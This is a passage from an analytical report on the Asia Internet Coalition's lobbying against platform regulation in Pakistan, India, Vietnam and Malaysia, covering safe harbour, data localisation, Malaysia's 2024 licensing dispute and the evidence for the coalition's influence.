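The president of the Internet Society's Hong Kong branch agreed with the AIC that the commissioner's powers were excessive, and worried that a vague definition of doxxing could make ordinary speech a crime. Pro-democracy activists feared that the government would use the law to cut off the local forum LIHKG and the messaging app Telegram, where dissidents shared information about protests. The AIC also opposed blocking whole websites, but in its letters it wrote more about the legal position of companies and their staff.

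### Who decides what is unlawful

The AIC's case against official power over speech rests largely on safe harbour. Paine told Khan in February 2020 that Pakistan's Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act already gave platforms this protection, and that the cabinet could not use rules made under the Act to create powers the Act did not provide. In June, the coalition asked in its *Industry Submission on Pakistan Citizens Protection (Against Online Harm) Rules 2020 Consultation* (2020) that platforms keep their protection when they voluntarily use automated tools to look for illegal content. Otherwise, a platform that searches for such content and misses some may be worse off than one that does not search.

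In the same submission, the AIC accepted that regulators could require companies to have systems to minimize harmful content. It preferred regulation that holds companies to "their own policies and procedures". This is more flexible than a fixed deadline for every post, and users would benefit from consistent enforcement. But it also lets companies write many of the standards the regulator would judge them by.

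The coalition's criticism of the PTA's powers was better founded. Under the June 2021 draft, the PTA could decide whether a post was lawful, order its removal and then hear requests to review its own decision. State agencies could ask it to remove content without the platform learning which agency had complained. Dawn's *Govt’s revised internet rules fuel tension with tech firms* (2021) reports Paine's objections alongside similar criticism from Pakistani campaigners. Usama Khilji of the rights group Bolo Bhi called the consultation an "insult" to the intelligence of those who took part, because the government had changed so little.

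Some campaigners also found the companies' warning useful. Asad Baig, founder of Media Matters for Democracy, told his organisation's publication, Digital Rights Monitor, that not taking the AIC's concerns seriously would be "highly ill advised". He shared its fear that the rules would push global companies out of Pakistan.

The campaigners wanted a different remedy from the AIC. The AIC asked the PTA to stay within section 37 of the Act, which lets it remove or block certain content, and to add proper safeguards. The campaigners Dawn interviewed wanted parliament to delete section 37. An association of online journalists endorsed the AIC's criticism of data localisation but argued that only constitutional courts could rule on the right to free expression, according to Naya Daur's *Joint Statement by Association of Pakistan’s Independent Online Journalism Platforms* (2020). In its December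 letter, the AIC instead envisaged the PTA drawing clear lines between legal and illegal speech within a narrower remit. Clear and predictable orders would solve much of a platform's problem but would not help a journalist whose article the PTA removed.

India shows how governments can use safe harbour to influence what platforms remove. Its IT Rules of February 2021 made this protection depend on new duties, which the government presented as a way to give users redress and curb the misuse of social media. The largest platforms had to appoint officers resident in India, including a compliance officer who could be prosecuted. Pakistan followed India's example when it demanded a local grievance officer. India's rules also required large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued, arguing that this would break its encryption.

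In April 2023 India amended the rules to provide for a government fact-check unit, whose stated aim was to stop false information about the government's business. If the unit labelled a post fake, false or misleading, a platform that left it up risked losing its safe harbour. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several press organisations challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court. The two judges hearing the case split in January 2024, the Supreme Court suspended the unit in March, and in September a third judge's opinion led the High Court to strike the provision down. The challengers objected that the government would be judging claims about itself, which resembles the AIC's complaint about the PTA, but this case was brought by people who publish rather than by platforms.

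Platforms in India still faced pressure after the victory, because the 2026 rules on synthetic content also shortened the deadline for removing unlawful posts.

### Keeping data in the country

Pakistan's November 2020 rules also required social media companies to set up data servers in the country once a data protection law took effect. In its December letter, the AIC said this would raise costs for businesses and consumers, make it harder for local firms to use global service providers, and "decrease the security of user data".

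The cost argument is sound, and a small foreign service might decide that Pakistan was not worth the expense. The security argument is weaker as a general rule. Extra sites give attackers more targets, and a ban on keeping copies abroad makes it harder to recover from a local failure, but a company can use the same encryption and security staff wherever its servers are. For many users the greater danger is that local officials can more easily seize a server or pressure the people who run it. Easier access is also one of the main reasons governments want data kept at home.

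Despite the AIC's objections, the final rules of 2021 kept a localisation requirement for social media companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Pakistan*.

Some Pakistani officials had defended the first version of their rules by pointing to Vietnam's Cybersecurity Law, which the National Assembly passed in June 2018 in the name of national security and public order. The law required online services to store certain user data in Vietnam and foreign providers to open an office there. Paine replied in his February 2020 letter that Vietnam had not implemented the law, and that governments, companies and civil society groups had expressed grave concerns about it. The law had formally taken effect in 2019, but the government had not yet issued the detailed regulations specifying what data companies had to store.

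Vietnam supplied those details in August 2022 with Decree 53. Vietnamese companies must store the specified data in Vietnam. A foreign company in one of ten listed sectors, including social media, has to do so only if someone has used its service to break the cybersecurity law and the company has failed to cooperate fully with the authorities. Once the minister of public security orders it to store the data, it has twelve months to comply. This is much cheaper for global platforms than a duty that applies to all of them from the start. But it gives them a reason to remove whatever the authorities ask, since cooperating lets them keep their data abroad.

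India moved further away from localisation. In 2018 a committee led by the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna proposed that companies keep a copy of all personal data in India, partly so that the police could obtain evidence without going through a foreign legal system. A 2019 bill limited the duty to sensitive and critical data. The government withdrew that bill in 2022, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets companies send data abroad except to countries that the government restricts. Foreign companies, several trade bodies and the United States government had all lobbied against localisation, so the change cannot be attributed to any one group. The rules that India issued under the Act in November 2025 could bring back some localisation, because they let the government name kinds of personal data that the most significant data-handling companies must keep in India.

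## The 2024 letter to Malaysia, and how much influence the coalition has

The AIC suffered a public defeat in Malaysia. In August 2024 it asked the prime minister to pause a plan to license social networks and messaging apps. Within five days it had rewritten its letter twice and the government had refused the request. Meta and Google then went a year without the licences, until the government treated their platforms as licensed without waiting for them to apply.

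### The plan and the letter

On 1 August 2024 the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the country's internet regulator, published an information paper on a licensing regime for social networks and messaging services. Any such service with at least eight million users in Malaysia would need a government licence to operate from 1 January 2025. *Tech giants* (Wong, 2024) listed nine services that qualified. Six belonged to three AIC members: Meta (Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp), Google (YouTube) and X. The other three were TikTok, Telegram and WeChat.

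Operating without a licence carried a fine of up to 500,000 ringgit (about US$115,000), up to five years in prison, or both. A provider that kept operating without one after conviction would owe another 1,000 ringgit a day. Meta made US$115,000 in revenue in less than half a minute that year, so the fine alone was unlikely to worry it.

The AIC wrote to Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim on 23 August, calling the licensing plan "unworkable" and asking him to pause it. It complained that there had been no formal public consultation before 1 August, leaving companies unsure what duties they would be accepting. The complaint was reasonable. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, expected applications as early as October but said in late August that the guidelines were still not final, according to Bangkok Post's *Malaysia shrugs off pushback on social media licensing*.

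The coalition also argued that the cost and complexity of complying would discourage investment. It wrote that introducing the change without a clear roadmap "risks destabilising an ecosystem that relies on innovation, flexibility, and openness" (The Star, *Grab claims not informed on open letter to PM*, 2024). The letter publicly contradicted Fahmi, who had recently met Meta, Google, TikTok and Tencent in Singapore and said that platforms had responded positively.

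On Monday 26 August, Grab, which had no service on the list, said that the plan did not affect its operations "and therefore we had no part in it". The AIC then issued a new version with "applicable representation", which cut the companies represented from 17 to six, Malaysiakini reported. The AIC also deleted the sentence "No platform can be expected to register under these conditions". Late that evening the letter disappeared from the coalition's website, and the AIC did not immediately respond when Reuters asked why, according to the South China Morning Post. Fahmi said a third version, with no company logos, followed the next morning.

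Six companies was still twice the number of coalition members with a service on the list. The deleted sentence was the letter's most forceful, because in it the coalition came close to announcing that the platforms would refuse to register. Without it, the letter was mainly a request for time and clarity.

Fahmi replied on 27 August. "We will not delay," he told reporters, according to the state news agency Bernama, and he called the letter strange because its content and logos kept changing. New Straits Times' *Fahmi* (2024) quoted him as saying, "They are big tech, but our laws are bigger". The Star's *No delays, govt firm on licensing for social media platforms* (2024) reported that he also said the AIC did not represent every platform and that some of its members had nothing to do with social media.

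Fahmi also disputed the complaint about consultation. He said MCMC had met the AIC in May, and the coalition had asked for a month to send its comments and then repeatedly postponed them. Both accounts can be true, because a meeting with a trade association in May is not a public consultation on rules published in August. But if he was right, the AIC had passed up a chance to influence the plan before the government announced it.

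### Licences without applications

By 1 January 2025 MCMC had licensed WeChat and TikTok, and Telegram soon followed. Press reports of the letter do not list the owners of these three platforms as AIC members. The three AIC members with services on the list gave different reasons for not having a licence. Bernama's *FOUR SOCIAL MEDIA PLATFORM PROVIDERS APPLY FOR LICENCE TO OPERATE IN MALAYSIA* (2025) reported that Meta had begun the process, X said it had fewer than eight million Malaysian users, and Google questioned whether the rules should cover YouTube. Fahmi replied that YouTube's short videos resembled TikTok's.

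Little changed over the next year. In March Meta still wanted to meet MCMC before completing its application, according to *Fahmi* (Rozlan, 2025). In July Malay Mail (2025) reported that the regulator was still discussing "implementation and enforcement issues" with Meta and Google. The government had said it would not block unlicensed platforms (Wong, 2025, *MCMC*), so it had little leverage except prosecution.

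Malaysia then gave its minister the power to treat a company as a licensee even if it has never applied, under a new section 46A of the Communications and Multimedia Act, in force since 11 February 2025. On 15 December 2025 the minister used this power for every service with at least eight million users, effective 1 January 2026. *MCMC's announcement* (2025), a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, describes the measure as aimed at large platforms that had not complied. Foreign companies must appoint a local representative but don't have to open an office, which is less than Pakistan demanded in 2020.

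X did not need a licence because it still reported fewer than eight million users. In January 2026, after people misused X's AI chatbot Grok, Fahmi said the government would review the threshold, according to Bernama's *Social Media Licence* (2026). The threshold was still eight million in July.

#### The Online Safety Act

Automatic licensing mattered because the Online Safety Act 2025, which took effect on the same day, applies to companies licensed under the older Act. If the government had kept waiting for applications, Facebook and YouTube could have avoided the new law by not applying.

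The Act goes well beyond the plan that the AIC called unworkable. Mayer Brown's *Short Deadlines, Significant Penalties* (2026) sets out the Act's deadlines. A platform must acknowledge a user's report of harmful content within one hour and assess it within twelve. If it does not dismiss a report of financial fraud or child sexual abuse material, it must immediately block the content for 24 hours. If it confirms the report, it must permanently remove the content within one hour. For other harmful content, such as material that may incite violence, the limits are four hours for blocking and twelve for removal. A company that breaches its main duties faces a penalty of up to 10 million ringgit, twenty times the maximum fine for operating without a licence. If a company commits an offence under the Act, its directors and compliance officers may also be liable.

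The Act contains some limits. It excludes private messaging features and requires platforms not to restrict users' expression unreasonably or disproportionately. A company can challenge some of MCMC's decisions before a tribunal, but cannot appeal the tribunal's ruling.

Two codes under the Act, on reducing risk and protecting children, took effect on 1 June 2026, when Malaysia also began enforcing a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Officials told platforms to check ages with government documents such as identity cards. The companies resisted, apparently because of privacy concerns, according to The Star's *Malaysia was confident in its social media ban* (2026), and children were still using TikTok in August.

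Licensed platforms have until 28 December 2026 to give MCMC their online safety plans, according to The Star's *Licensed platform service providers must submit online safety plans by Dec 28* (2026). The government may also extend licensing to online marketplaces. The Star's *Communications Ministry, MCMC studying licensing models for e-commerce platforms* (2026) reported on 30 November that officials were considering two models. Depending on how they define a marketplace, licensing could affect AIC members that had no stake in the 2024 dispute.

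### How to judge the coalition's influence

Governments often revise their rules, and several groups usually ask for the same revision. So a change counts as evidence of the AIC's influence only if it came after the coalition objected and addressed that objection. There must also be some sign that the objection was a cause, such as an official's statement, an internal document or wording copied from a submission.

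On 27 February 2026, two days before Vietnam's AI law took effect, the Washington trade body CCIA asked for an 18-month moratorium on it. The law took effect on time, but existing AI systems have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, according to Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*. The legislature had already passed these transition periods as part of the law in December 2025, so they were not a response to CCIA's request.

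Two changes followed the AIC's letter to Malaysia. The first was a public consultation in October 2024 on a draft code of conduct for platforms, which drew 21 written submissions. This partly answered the AIC's complaint about consultation, but it lasted only 14 days and covered a code of best practice, not the compulsory licensing the AIC had objected to. The government never consulted the public on whether to license platforms, and it kept the starting date for licensing.

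The second change was the switch to automatic licensing. Companies no longer had to apply, but they took on all the duties of a licensee, so the switch can hardly count as a concession.

There is no good evidence that the AIC caused even the consultation, and no known official document credits its letter. The South China Morning Post reported that the consultation followed pushback from both internet firms and free speech advocates. On 26 June 2024, two months before the AIC's letter, the free expression group ARTICLE 19 and 66 partners wrote to Anwar, asking him to make consultation with experts and the public a regular practice (*Stop The Move Towards Silencing the People of Malaysia*, 2024).

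These groups objected mainly because they feared censorship. ARTICLE 19 noted that Meta had reported more than 4,700 items flagged by MCMC in the second half of 2023, including criticism of the government. It proposed an independent council with members from outside government to oversee how platforms moderate content. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Letter to the Prime Minister of Malaysia on Recent Digital Regulations* (2024) warned that the minister could approve or reject licences without adequate checks, and that the underlying Act broadly prohibits "offensive" content. It also said that licensing could stifle innovation, much as the AIC had argued. Google and Meta belong to the Global Network Initiative, so its support is less independent than ARTICLE 19's.

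Meta and Google had more effect by refusing to get licensed than the AIC had with its letter. The government rejected the coalition's request for a pause, yet both companies went without a licence throughout 2025. As in Pakistan, the government did not want to block services that so many people used. The companies would have had this bargaining power even without an association.

The evidence is no stronger in the other cases where an outsider might credit the AIC. In India, MeitY softened its 2024 AI advisory after start-up founders such as Perplexity's Aravind Srinivas attacked it, and dropped the minimum label size after IAMAI objected. The AIC is not known to have objected to either. The strongest case for the coalition's influence is the assurance about local staff in Hong Kong, which followed its letter and met its main complaint. But no official is known to have credited the AIC, and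 the head of the Internet Society's Hong Kong branch had also criticised the bill.

Private meetings may have achieved more than any of these letters, but without a record of them, neither the AIC nor its critics can show that they did.

### Criticism and the coalition's answers

Emmanuel Samarathisa, a Malaysian journalist, read the 2024 letter as a threat. In *Malaysia's social media licensing sees pushback* (Samarathisa, 2024), he wrote that technology investments might suffer if the companies and the government reached an impasse. Anwar's government regularly publicised such investments, so the warning concerned something it valued. In the letter itself, the AIC said it shared the government's concerns about scams, gambling and harm to children, and wanted to work on solutions.

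A company may fairly warn a government that a rule will reduce investment, but the AIC's warnings have not been reliable predictions. Google began building a US$2 billion data centre and cloud region in Malaysia on 1 October 2024, less than six weeks after the letter, with the licensing deadline still in place. The largest platforms also stayed in Pakistan and Hong Kong after similar warnings.

The coalition's promise to help with scams has drawn criticism too. Wong called Meta "defiant" for operating without a licence while still carrying scam advertisements aimed at Malaysians. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about a tenth of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad.

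A second Reuters investigation, in December 2025, covered Japan, where Meta feared that regulators would make it verify every advertiser. According to the documents Reuters saw, Meta's staff worked out which terms people used to look for scams in its public advertising library, then searched for those terms and deleted the suspicious advertisements they found. Meta replied that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on its platforms. That is true of the advertisements it deleted, but the deletions also made the remaining problem harder for regulators to see. Meta did this itself, so the episode is not evidence of how the AIC behaves, but it shows that a member's most effective lobbying may not go through the association.

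The best-supported complaint about the AIC is that it speaks for companies that have not approved its text. Grab made this complaint directly, and Fahmi used the changing logos to discredit the letter. The coalition corrected the letter by reissuing it on behalf of fewer companies, but it has not publicly explained how Grab's name got on it or whether members now approve letters in advance.

The AIC does not disclose its funding, which is a weakness, and in 2024 Malaysia had no public register where lobbyists had to declare their spending. The AIC is not known to have addressed this. It could say that the first version of its letter displayed its members' logos, but the last version displayed none.

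ARTICLE 19's call for regular consultation implies that citizens' groups had too little access to the government. The AIC and its members had some access. MCMC met the coalition in May 2024, and Fahmi met several companies in Singapore and then offered the AIC another meeting. But the coalition complained that the government had not formally consulted industry either.

In Malaysia the gap in access may have been fairly small. ARTICLE 19 and the Centre for Independent Journalism, a Malaysian group, had also taken part in earlier consultations and advised against hasty licensing, according to ARTICLE 19's *Malaysia*. Malay Mail (2026) reported that respondents to MCMC's 2026 consultation on the two safety codes included the US-ASEAN Business Council, ARTICLE 19, Unicef and the Malaysian Bar. The evidence of unequal access is better for ASEAN's AI guide, which technology companies saw in draft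 before the public did.
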